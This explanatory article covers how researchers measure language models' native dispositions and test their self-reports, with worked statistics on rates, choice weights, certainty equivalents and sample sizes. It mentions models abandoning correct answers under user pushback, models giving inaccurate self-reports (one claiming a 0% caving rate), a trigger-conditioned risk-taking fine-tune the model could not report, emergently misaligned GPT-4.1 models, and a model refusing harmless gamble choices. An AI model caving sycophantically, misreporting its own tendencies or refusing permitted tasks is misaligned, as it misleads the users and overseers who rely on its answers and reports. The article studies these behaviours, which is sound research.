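# Measuring a language model's native dispositions as a check on its self-reports

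## What is a native disposition, and why does it have to be measured?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most testing measures what these models can do, but a model also has tendencies. Examples are how readily it gives up a correct answer when a user objects and how much risk it accepts when choosing between two investments. Most of these tendencies result from training without developers choosing them individually, and their strength is unknown until someone measures it.

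A questionnaire costs far less than a full behavioral evaluation, so people ask a model how it would act and treat the answer as a prediction, a practice described in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026). *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points to situations where developers may have little else to go on, such as long tasks in which a model works with tools, because tests of those are expensive to build and hard to run faithfully. How far to trust a model's answers there depends on how well its answers match its behavior in situations where researchers can observe both.

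### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the process as a loop: the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token joins the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. Usually the program picks that token by a weighted random draw, which researchers call sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, its logit z, and the program divides every logit by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the formula. With $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ for its logit, it reads

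$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, and the model's reply depends on whether the next token begins an apology (logit 1) or a defense of the answer (logit 2), ignoring all other tokens. The apology has a probability of 12% at temperature 0.5, 27% at temperature 1, and 38% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the program always picks the token with the highest logit, so the apology never appears. An observer who read only temperature-0 replies would conclude that this model never caves.

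The same coding prompt, sent twice at a nonzero temperature, yields different programs, which may differ in a variable name or in the whole algorithm. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code generation, treats this variance as a real feature of the model, not a bug. A tendency is a property of the distribution of outputs, and one output is a single sample from that distribution. Temperature changes the distribution, so it is part of the elicitation, meaning the whole procedure (prompt, format, sampling settings and scoring) that draws out a behavior or an answer.

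### How a model comes to be

The logits depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those numbers at some point in training. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages on selected data. The checkpoint at the end of these stages is the base model. It can continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

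Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for answers that score well, for instance because a program can verify them. Any checkpoint after one of these stages counts as a post-trained model, so one base model can have many post-trained versions. Olmo 3 branches from one base model into a line that reasons at length, a line for ordinary conversation and a line that goes straight to reinforcement learning, and its developers released the intermediate checkpoints. Other developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference optimization and a final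 alignment stage, in that order. The border between base and post-trained models is also a little blurred, since the Olmo team deliberately mixed instruction data into the later part of base training.

A model can acquire tendencies during both pretraining and post-training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects a model's inclinations as well as its capabilities. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which tested 56 models, identifies post-training as a driver of a model's apparent personality. A description of Olmo 3's disposition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the checkpoint.

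### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, which researchers express as a rate, a weight or a threshold. A rate might be how often the model abandons a correct answer under pushback. A weight might be how much price matters relative to noise when the model chooses a washing machine. A threshold might be the smallest sure payment the model accepts instead of a gamble. A condition is one defined situation in which researchers measure the rate. In Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test, each subject in a standard exam set is a condition, so the same model has one rate for chemistry and another for law.

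Philosophers have long used "disposition" in much the same sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the name dispositionalism for the view that to want something is to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. To measure these dispositions, an experimenter has to create some of the possible circumstances, because a log of past conversations covers only those that happened to arise.

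A disposition is different from a capability, though a careless test confuses the two. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight bias towards red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the bias would have to be much stronger. Neither mistake would mean that the system cannot compare two numbers. The paper also notes that more of a capability never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a reckless gambler and one too cautious to bet both do badly. To separate tendency from capability, the paper's tests use questions so easy that ability would not decide the outcome. Blandfort and Pawar's pushback rate works similarly, since only a model that had the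 right answer can abandon it.

Nor is a disposition the same as a stated value. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, took statements from psychological questionnaires, reworded them as statements about the advice a model gives, and built realistic dilemmas in which one action fits the statement and the other goes against it. They sampled 20 free-form replies per dilemma at temperature 1.0 and took the share that recommended the action expressing the trait. Among the 25 models, many endorsed the view that one should think before acting and then frequently recommended the impulsive course. Because the statements and the dilemmas concern the same thing, advice, one cannot put the gap down to a questionnaire about feelings that a chatbot does not have. (Their prompts did forbid the model to hedge, so the result covers the cases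 in which it commits itself.)

A model's self-report is what it says about its own behavior when asked, without performing that behavior in the same context. The contexts are kept separate because a model that has just made ten risky choices could base its answer on the record of those choices.

### Putting a disposition in on purpose

The easiest way to learn whether models can report on themselves is to train a tendency into a model and then ask about it, as Betley, Bao and colleagues did in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). To instill a taste for risk, for example, the experimenter fine-tunes the model on many choices between a risky and a safe option, so that it learns to always take the risky one. Nothing in the training data labels that option as risky, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) stress in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The experimenter then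 asks the model about itself in a fresh context. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who repeated the experiment on an open model in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, give sample questions: whether the model prefers risk or safety, answered in one word, or where its risk predisposition lies between 0 and 100.

The tendency here is an instilled disposition, which an experimenter creates by fine-tuning a model towards a known target, so that the experimenter knows the intended answer. The models tended to give that answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes an example in which models were asked how they would describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and they answered "Risk-seeking". Bozoukov and colleagues classified all of their risk-trained model's answers as self-aware, even when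 they had altered only one layer of the network. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models to behave harmfully and then trained them to stop. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training than before it or after the second.

Researchers disagree about what this proves about self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that the result requires privileged access to the model's own internals. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, are more careful. They say that either the model has some access to its tendency, or the training that put in the risky choices also put in a habit of describing itself as risk-seeking. Their reading seems right, because Wang and colleagues found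 that much of the fine-tuning amounted to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, pushing it towards a general concept of risk or of safety. For a model trained to be safe, "cautious" was among the words closest to that vector. Such a push would change both the choices and the self-description without the model inspecting anything.

Steering a model can change its self-reports without changing its behavior, or its behavior without changing its self-reports. Kocielnik and colleagues added steering vectors, extracted by several methods, to four open models and compared the effects with those of random vectors. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving or outgoing people shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but shifted play in two gambling games in none of 40. Vectors built from a model's own choices in the games changed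 play in all 16 combinations but hardly changed the self-reports. So a changed self-description is weak evidence that behavior has changed.

### The target, the enacted value and the report

Betley and colleagues' design can test whether a model's self-report points in the right direction, but little more. If a model trained to take risks rates itself 90 out of 100, the experimenter can tell that the rating is on the right side of the scale, but not whether 90 is more accurate than 70. Judging accuracy requires distinguishing the target value the experimenter aimed for in training, the enacted value the model actually acts on, and the reported value it gives when asked.

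Suppose a model is trained to give quietness a weight of 80 when judging washing machines, but it ends up acting on a weight of 50 and reports 50. Its self-report is accurate, but comparing the report with the training target would show a 30-point error. If the model had reported 80, the same comparison would show no error, even though the model does not act on that weight.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) measure all of these values separately. They train a model to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character has five randomly drawn weights that are never stated in the training data. They recover the enacted weights from the trained model's choices by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor influences a yes-or-no decision. In separate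 contexts, they ask the model to give the weights as numbers and average its answers. They then compute how well the enacted weights correlate with the target weights and with the reported weights. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relation. At one checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model, the enacted weights correlated with the target at 0.82 but with the reported weights at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report anything. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the choices well, but their reported weights ended up negatively correlated with their enacted weights.

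Even an instilled disposition needs checking, because training can instill it imperfectly. When Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using random weights, the weights recovered from the models' choices correlated with the targets at .84 and .87. That leaves roughly a quarter to three tenths of the variation to imperfect learning and estimation error. Training can also succeed while the model's self-report fails. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model did so almost perfectly on new examples, but was worse than the untrained model at reporting that the trigger existed.

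A native disposition is one that a model has from its ordinary training and that no experimenter set to a known value. Developers may have influenced it, for instance by rewarding answers that stand up to pushback, but they did not aim for specific rates such as 12% in chemistry and 30% in law. Because there is no target value, researchers have to estimate the enacted value from the model's observed behavior. They score the self-report against this estimate, called the behavioral ground truth, which always has some error despite its name.

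A native disposition has no known target to check the measurement against. In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, the correlation of 0.92 between the target weights and those estimated from the model's choices is evidence that both the training and the measuring method worked, because a bad method could not have recovered weights it had never seen. Without a target, a poor method can go unnoticed. Random targets also prevent a model from succeeding by common sense, which it could do when reporting native tendencies. In the same experiments, all models above the smallest size reported their weights better than chance before any training on preferences, and the researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

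A model may have no stable disposition to measure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* leaves open whether models need different tests or lack stable dispositions altogether. It also leaves open what should count as the individual being tested. The study treated each model in its default state as one respondent, and someone who gives the model a persona first may be measuring something else.

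A model's self-report can't be checked without measuring the behavior it describes. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, how often it would give up a correct answer under pushback in each subject. It answered 0% every time. Nothing in the wording of those answers shows that any are false, but the model's measured rates vary from subject to subject, so at least some of them must be above zero.

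## How is a tendency turned into a number?

The kind of number that suits a tendency depends on what the model does in the test. Some tests record whether a behavior occurred, some record a choice between two options, and some produce a free-form reply that a person or another model must grade.

### Rates

A rate is the share of opportunities in which the behavior occurred. If a model had $n$ opportunities in a condition and showed the behavior in $k$ of them, the estimated rate is

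$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}$$

In an invented example, a model answers 50 of 80 chemistry questions correctly, a simulated user objects to each correct answer, and the model abandons 6 of them. Its estimated rate of abandoning correct answers is 6/50, or 12%. Dividing by all 80 questions would give 7.5%, and a model that knew less chemistry would seem firmer simply because it had fewer correct answers to abandon.

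Almost any behavior can be expressed as a rate once someone has decided what counts as an opportunity and what counts as the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar use rates for nine evaluations. In their test of demographic bias, a condition is one type of decision combined with one demographic group, and in their tests of models acting as agents, it is a whole scenario. Changes of answer are easy to count when the model answers with a letter, and harder to count when it replies that the user has a point but the original answer probably stands.

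### Weights inferred from choices

Many tendencies are trade-offs, and a rate describes a trade-off badly. A model might choose the quieter of two condos 60% of the time, but that figure depends on how much bigger or cheaper the noisier ones happened to be. Researchers therefore assume that the model gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted attributes of each option and leans towards the option with the higher total. Plunkett and colleagues estimate the weights by logistic regression on the differences between the options. Written out for five attributes, the model chooses option $a$ over option $b$ with probability

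$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1d_1+w_2d_2+\dots+w_5d_5)}}, \qquad d_i=\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of that attribute in the two options. Dividing by the attribute's range puts square meters and decibels on a common scale. When the weighted differences sum to zero, the probability is 50%.

An invented set of condo choices shows how to calculate the weights. Each condo has a floor area between 50 and 150 square meters and a quietness score between 0 and 10, and differences in both are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set of pairs, the condos are the same size but condo $a$ scores 5 points higher for quiet, so the difference in quiet is 0.5 and the difference in area is 0. The model picks $a$ in 82% of these pairs. The odds are 82 to 18, and their natural logarithm, which equals the weighted sum in this formula,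 is about 1.5. Half the weight on quiet is therefore 1.5, and the weight is 3. In pairs that are equally quiet but where $a$ is 50 square meters larger, the model picks $a$ 73% of the time, which gives a weight of 2 on area.

The researcher can now use the two weights to predict choices the model has not been offered. If condo $a$ is 4 points quieter but 60 square meters smaller, the sum is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, and the model should pick each condo about half the time. If it picks the quiet one 90% of the time, a weighted sum describes its choices poorly.

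Real experiments vary all the attributes at once, and the regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models, Plunkett and colleagues collected 100 choices per character, all at temperature 0. Repeating a pair at temperature 0 would add little, so the information comes from having many different pairs. If a model follows its rule without exception, larger weights always fit better, and the estimates would grow without limit. Plunkett and colleagues prevent this by assuming beforehand that each weight is probably close to zero.

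The size of a single weight means little. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that multiplying all the weights and the amount of randomness in the choices by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Weights of 3 and 2 predict the same probabilities as weights of 6 and 4 with twice the randomness, so only the ratio of 3 to 2 describes the model.

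Yamin and colleagues estimate such ratios for medical decisions. The model sees a patient's data and declares the patient ill, declares the patient healthy, or defers. The researchers look for the costs of a false alarm ($c_{FP}$), a missed illness ($c_{FN}$) and a deferral that best account for its decisions. They model the probability of decision $a$ as

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\ell(a')}}$$

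where $\ell(a)$ is the cost the model should expect from that decision. If the model believes that the patient is ill with probability $p$, declaring illness has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and declaring health has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The method needs $p$ as well as the decision, so Yamin and colleagues ask the model for the probability in a separate context.

Suppose a model declares patients ill once it reports a 20% chance of illness, and never defers. At that threshold, 0.8 $c_{FP}$ equals 0.2 $c_{FN}$, so the model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If its actual probability at that point was 50%, the same decisions would imply that it treats the two errors as equally bad. Yamin and colleagues tested how much such misreporting matters by adding random noise to the reported probabilities. Noise of about 10% changed the typical cost ratio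 by at most 2.5%. This test covers random errors in reporting, but a model that always understates its probabilities would still distort the ratio.

### Certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a model finds exactly as attractive as a gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, adapt the method from experiments on people. In one of their tests the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and the alternative is a sure payment. They vary the payment from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one and put each choice to the model 50 times. The share of sure choices rises with the payment, and the researchers fit a curve to it:

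$$P(\text{sure}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1u)}}, \qquad u=\frac{x-L}{H-L}, \qquad u_{CE}=-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

The payment is $x$, and $L$ and $H$ are the lowest and highest amounts on the scale, so $u$ runs from 0 to 1. The certainty equivalent $u_{CE}$ is the value of $u$ where the curve crosses 50%.

In an invented example with payments from 0 to 20 tokens, the fit gives $\beta_0=-8$ and $\beta_1=20$. The curve crosses 50% at $u=0.4$, which is 8 tokens. A risk-neutral model would switch at 10 tokens, the gamble's average value, so this model gives up 2 tokens to avoid the risk. This difference is called the risk premium.

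Premiums from different gambles are hard to compare because the largest possible premium depends on the payoffs. A model that always took the lowest sure payment on the scale would show a premium of only 15% of the average payoff for a gamble that pays 85 or 115 tokens, but 100% for one that pays 0 or 200. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore compare positions on the 0-to-1 scale, where 0.5 means risk-neutral for every gamble with even odds.

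The spacing of the payments limits how precisely the method can estimate a model's certainty equivalent. Several models in the study had an estimated certainty equivalent of 9.50 for a gamble worth 10 on average, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98. Those figures fit a model that gambles when the sure payment is 9 and takes the sure payment when it is 10. Its choices don't show where between 9 and 10 it would switch.

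### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Some preferences have no attributes to list, such as a preference for one policy over another. The researcher can still offer the outcomes in pairs and look for a single scale that accounts for the choices. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats the appeal of each outcome as a quantity that varies around an average. With $\mu$ for the average, which serves as the utility, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance, the usual formula is

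$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns a distance into a probability: a distance of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model chooses saving pandas over saving elephants 84% of the time, and elephants over cockroaches 93% of the time. If each option's variance is 0.5, the distances are 1 and 1.5, so pandas and cockroaches lie 2.5 apart, and the model should choose pandas over cockroaches more than 99% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, no single scale would fit its choices.

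Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models over four sets of outcomes, each with 136 to 168 members. They showed each sampled pair in both orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first, and set aside 5% of the pairs for testing. The fitted utilities predicted the model's choice in 94.4% of these pairs on average and 88.9% in the worst case. They also checked whether saving more members of the same group ranked higher than saving fewer, and it almost always did. Easy pairs probably raised the accuracy, since three of the sets contained outcomes that differed in how many lives they saved. Average accuracy was lowest for political policies, which had no such numbers.

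### Ratings of free replies

People mostly use chatbots for open-ended conversation, where no option is there to count. Researchers then collect replies and have graders rate each one for a trait, such as caution. The model's score is the average over its $N$ ratings:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} r_s$$

If graders rate five replies from one model 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4 for unrequested extras, and five from another 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, the models' average scores are 4.0 and 2.4 (these numbers are also invented). The difference between the models is more meaningful than either score because the scale has no natural zero.

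In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used 20 prompts that invited certain behaviors without requiring them and sampled five replies to each prompt from each of the 25 models. Three judge models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The human raters practiced first, and they saw the rating statements in a normal or reversed wording at random, so that a habit of agreeing with statements would not raise every score.

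Human raters disagree a good deal. In that study, only 18% to 43% of the variation in ratings, depending on the trait, came from differences between the replies. Averaging reduces the effect of this disagreement, and each model's score was based on a median of 37 ratings. Contreras checked the averages by splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing the halves. Agreement was moderate at best, with reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62.

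Model judges are cheaper and more consistent than human raters, but they favour longer text. Their wordiness ratings of replies correlated with word count at 0.87, against 0.44 for the human raters. People seem to distinguish long answers from padded ones more than the judges do. When Zhou and Ackerman had three model judges compare essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, the panel tended to pick the longer text in all three genres. This may be partly justified, since a longer incident report can contain more of the needed detail.

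Using several judges doesn't remove a fault they share. Contreras had models rate their own responsiveness, meaning how far they adapt to the user and engage with the request. These self-ratings correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but with human ratings at only 0.18, even though judges and people agreed fairly well. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. The evidence is weak, with 25 models and one uncorrected test at p = 0.04. But if judges' ratings and self-reports reflect the same idea of a good assistant, an inaccurate self-report can look accurate.

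Counting keywords avoids judgment, but it may not measure the trait. Contreras counted phrases typical of refusals and compared the counts with human ratings of how guarded each model was. The correlation was −0.42, meaning that models that used more of these phrases tended to be rated less guarded, so Contreras discarded the measure. Word count passed the same check against human ratings of wordiness.

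To validate a rating scale, a researcher has to show that raters agree, that a model's average stays similar across different sets of ratings, and that it correlates with an independent measure of the same trait. The researcher also has to check whether the answer format affects the result. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), none of eleven models differed significantly from human judgments when they answered on a rating scale, but nine did when they wrote open-ended replies. The human judgments came from only four people and 20 scenarios, so the exact differences are uncertain.

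### What the numbers leave out

A rate of 20% can come from a model that gives way one time in five on every question, or from a model that always gives way on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest. Telling these apart requires running each question several times. Attribute weights rest on the assumption that a large advantage in one attribute can make up for a disadvantage in another. That assumption fails for a model that rejects every condo beside a highway, however cheap or spacious, but the regression still produces a weight for quiet.

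A certainty equivalent shows where a model switches but not how sharply. One model may switch between 7 and 9 tokens while another wavers from 3 to 13, and both will have a certainty equivalent of 8. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore report the sharpness separately. They also point out that a low certainty equivalent can mean either dislike of risk or little use for extra money, and that gambles with even odds don't measure how a model treats a small chance of disaster. Some models produce no usable number. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused so many of the choices that they left it out of the analysis.

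Utilities describe which outcome a model picks when asked, and they may not predict its other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who did not know about the outcomes compared texts written for outcomes the model ranked high with texts written for those it ranked low. The texts for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written when the model was simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect better writing. The result covers only writing quality in seven models, and other behavior might still follow the ranking.

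Finally, an average rating can hide differences in how a model behaves across prompts. A model that is terse about code and long-winded about relationships can have the same average as one that is moderately wordy about everything.

### A number that a self-report can match

A self-report can be checked against a test only if the question asks for the quantity the test measured. Plunkett and colleagues do this with two nearly identical prompts. In one, the model sees two vacuum systems and answers A or B. In the other, it sees the same kind of choice but must say how heavily it weighted each of the five attributes, from −100 to 100, without revealing its decision. The regression weights estimated from the A or B answers are on a different scale from the reported weights, so a regression weight of 3 can't be subtracted from a reported weight of 60. They therefore compare the two sets of weights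 by correlation, which ignores the overall scale, so a model that reported exactly half of each measured weight would get a perfect score.

Rates allow a stricter comparison, because the model can report a percentage and the test yields one. With $y_i$ for the measured rate in condition $i$, $s_i$ for the self-reported rate and $C$ for the number of conditions, Blandfort and Pawar compute the average size of the error and its average direction, alongside the correlation:

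$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|s_i-y_i|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(s_i-y_i)$$

Suppose a model's measured rates in three subjects are 10%, 20% and 30%. If it reports 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the error and the bias are both 30 points. If it reports 20% every time, the bias is zero and the error is under 7 points, but the reports don't show which subject is worst, and Blandfort and Pawar score the correlation as zero. A developer choosing which subjects to test further needs the reports to rank the subjects correctly, while one deciding whether the model is firm enough to release needs the reported rates to be accurate.

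A trait word such as "verbose" is harder to check because it can refer to more than one quantity. In Contreras's data, self-rated verbosity correlated at 0.40 with human ratings of wordiness but at only 0.12 with word count. Both figures are imprecise because the sample was only 25 models. Whether the self-report counts as accurate depends partly on which measure the researcher chooses.

Cost ratios avoid this problem. If a model reports that missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the report has the same unit as the ratio estimated from its decisions. Yamin and colleagues calculated what share of a model's medical decisions each set of costs would reproduce. The costs that the models reported for the task in general reproduced between 24% and 58% of decisions, depending on the model, and the costs estimated from behavior reproduced between 61% and 82%. The comparison somewhat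 favors the estimated costs, since the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Even so, the self-reports did badly. With three possible answers, random guessing would be expected to match about a third of decisions, but the costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched only 24%.

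## How many samples does a trustworthy estimate need?

Researchers estimate rates, weights and certainty equivalents from a limited number of replies, so a second batch would give somewhat different values. How many replies they need depends on how small a difference they want to detect. A handful can show that a self-report of 90% is wrong when the true rate is 20%, but telling 12% from 15% takes hundreds.

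### Drawing replies and attaching an interval

The researcher first fixes the prompt, the sampling settings and the scoring rule, and decides how many replies to collect. Someone who stops as soon as the behavior has appeared often enough will overstate its rate. Each reply should come from a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no record of earlier replies, because a model that can see its last answer may repeat it or deliberately vary it. The researcher then works out the rate and attaches an interval. With $\hat{p}$ for the measured rate and $n$ for the number of independent replies, the usual calculation is

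$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \hat{p} \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. If many researchers repeated the procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to use this old formula because most published question-and-answer scores for language models had no interval.

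The model that abandoned 6 of 50 correct chemistry answers did so 12% of the time, with a standard error of 4.6 points and a 95% interval from 3% to 21%. If that model reports that it abandons correct answers 20% of the time, the test can't show that the report is wrong. To get a margin of 5 points either way at a rate near 50%, the researcher needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 independent replies. Halving the margin takes four times as many. Testing 50 school subjects with 385 replies each would take 19,250 replies, and two or three of the 50 intervals would probably still miss the true rate.

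Differences between conditions are harder to measure than single rates. If the model gives way on 12% of 50 chemistry questions and 30% of 50 law questions, the difference is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 16. The researcher can say that the model gives way less often on chemistry questions, but not whether the gap is 5 points or 30.

The formula is unreliable with very few replies. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for one exercise was to call any of a list of built-in functions. The model answered 0.92, but only one of its five sampled programs called any of them. The formula gives 20% plus or minus 35 points, a range that includes negative rates. An exact calculation, which keeps every rate that could plausibly have produced one in five, gives an interval from about 0.5% to 72%. The self-report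 is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 92% would produce a count this low about once in 5,000 tries. But its error could be anywhere from 20 to 91 points.

Small samples can also reverse a verdict. In another of their examples, two of five programs used a loop under the original prompt and all five did under an edited one. The majority had changed, so the model's prediction of no change scored zero. If one more of the original programs had used a loop, the prediction would have been correct. Zeng and colleagues average over many examples, which makes the overall score more reliable but not any single verdict.

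### Replies that share a prompt

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 replies by sending each of 20 prompts 50 times. They are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the model's behavior on chemistry questions, since the model may nearly always give way on some questions and hardly ever on others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. With $m$ replies per prompt, $n$ replies in total and $\rho$ for the share of the variation that comes from differences between prompts, the effective number of replies is

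$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the design effect. If $\rho$ is 0, every prompt has the same rate and each reply counts as an independent sample. If $\rho$ is 1, a given prompt produces the same outcome every time, so repeats add nothing. With $\rho = 0.3$ and 50 replies per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 64 independent ones.

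| Prompts × replies each | Total replies | Effective replies at ρ = 0.3 | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 64 | ±12 points |
| 20 × 500 | 10,000 | 66 | ±12 points |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 270 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Sampling ten times as many replies to the same 20 prompts barely reduces the margin of error, because 20 prompts can never give more information than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent replies. Writing 80 new prompts halves the margin without requiring more replies.

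A $\rho$ of 0.3 is not extreme. In one of Miller's examples, the rates for individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The differences between questions then contribute a variance of 1/12 and the randomness of single replies contributes 1/6, so $\rho$ is one third. Sampling each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, and sampling six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of samples per question can cut it by more than two thirds.

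A researcher can get a valid interval without knowing $\rho$ by following Miller's advice to average the replies to each question first and compute the standard error from those averages. If 20 prompts have rates with a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error is 28/√20, or 6.3 points, and the margin is again 12. Prompts can also be related. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so some 9,600 questions gave an estimate only as precise as about 1,000 independent questions would. For the same reason, a reworded copy of a question doesn't count as a new question, although Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, found that rewording changed whether an answer was correct more often than resampling did.

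The correction applies only if the 20 prompts are a sample from a larger set. Someone who wants the average rate on exactly those 20 prompts can use all 1,000 replies, with a margin below 3 points. But a self-report about "chemistry questions" concerns the larger set, so checking it requires the wider interval.

The same arithmetic tells a researcher in advance whether a comparison is worth running. When two models answer the same questions, Miller compares them question by question, so that a question both find hard doesn't count as a difference between them. The number of questions needed is

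$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference between models A and B worth detecting, $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true per-question differences, $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a model's single replies, and $K$ is the number of replies that model gives per question. The first factor, 2.8², gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 200 questions, rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each model, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' rates, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points with one reply per question from each model and 7 with ten. More replies cannot reduce it below about 6.

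### Temperature 0 and token probabilities

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the sampling noise, but the model then gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so the measured rate for a single prompt is either 0% or 100%. Miller advises against this unless the researcher wants to know how the model behaves at temperature 0. In his example, a model takes a true/false test on which its chance of success varies evenly from one third to 1 across questions. At temperature 1 its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gets the questions above 50% right and the others wrong, which raises the average to 75%. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold, and only adding new questions can reduce its effect on the estimate.

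Even at temperature 0, a model's answers aren't perfectly repeatable, because the systems that run the models are not fully deterministic. When Faghih and colleagues sent the same wording repeatedly at that setting, the correctness of the answer differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. That variation doesn't measure how often the model would behave differently at the temperature its users get.

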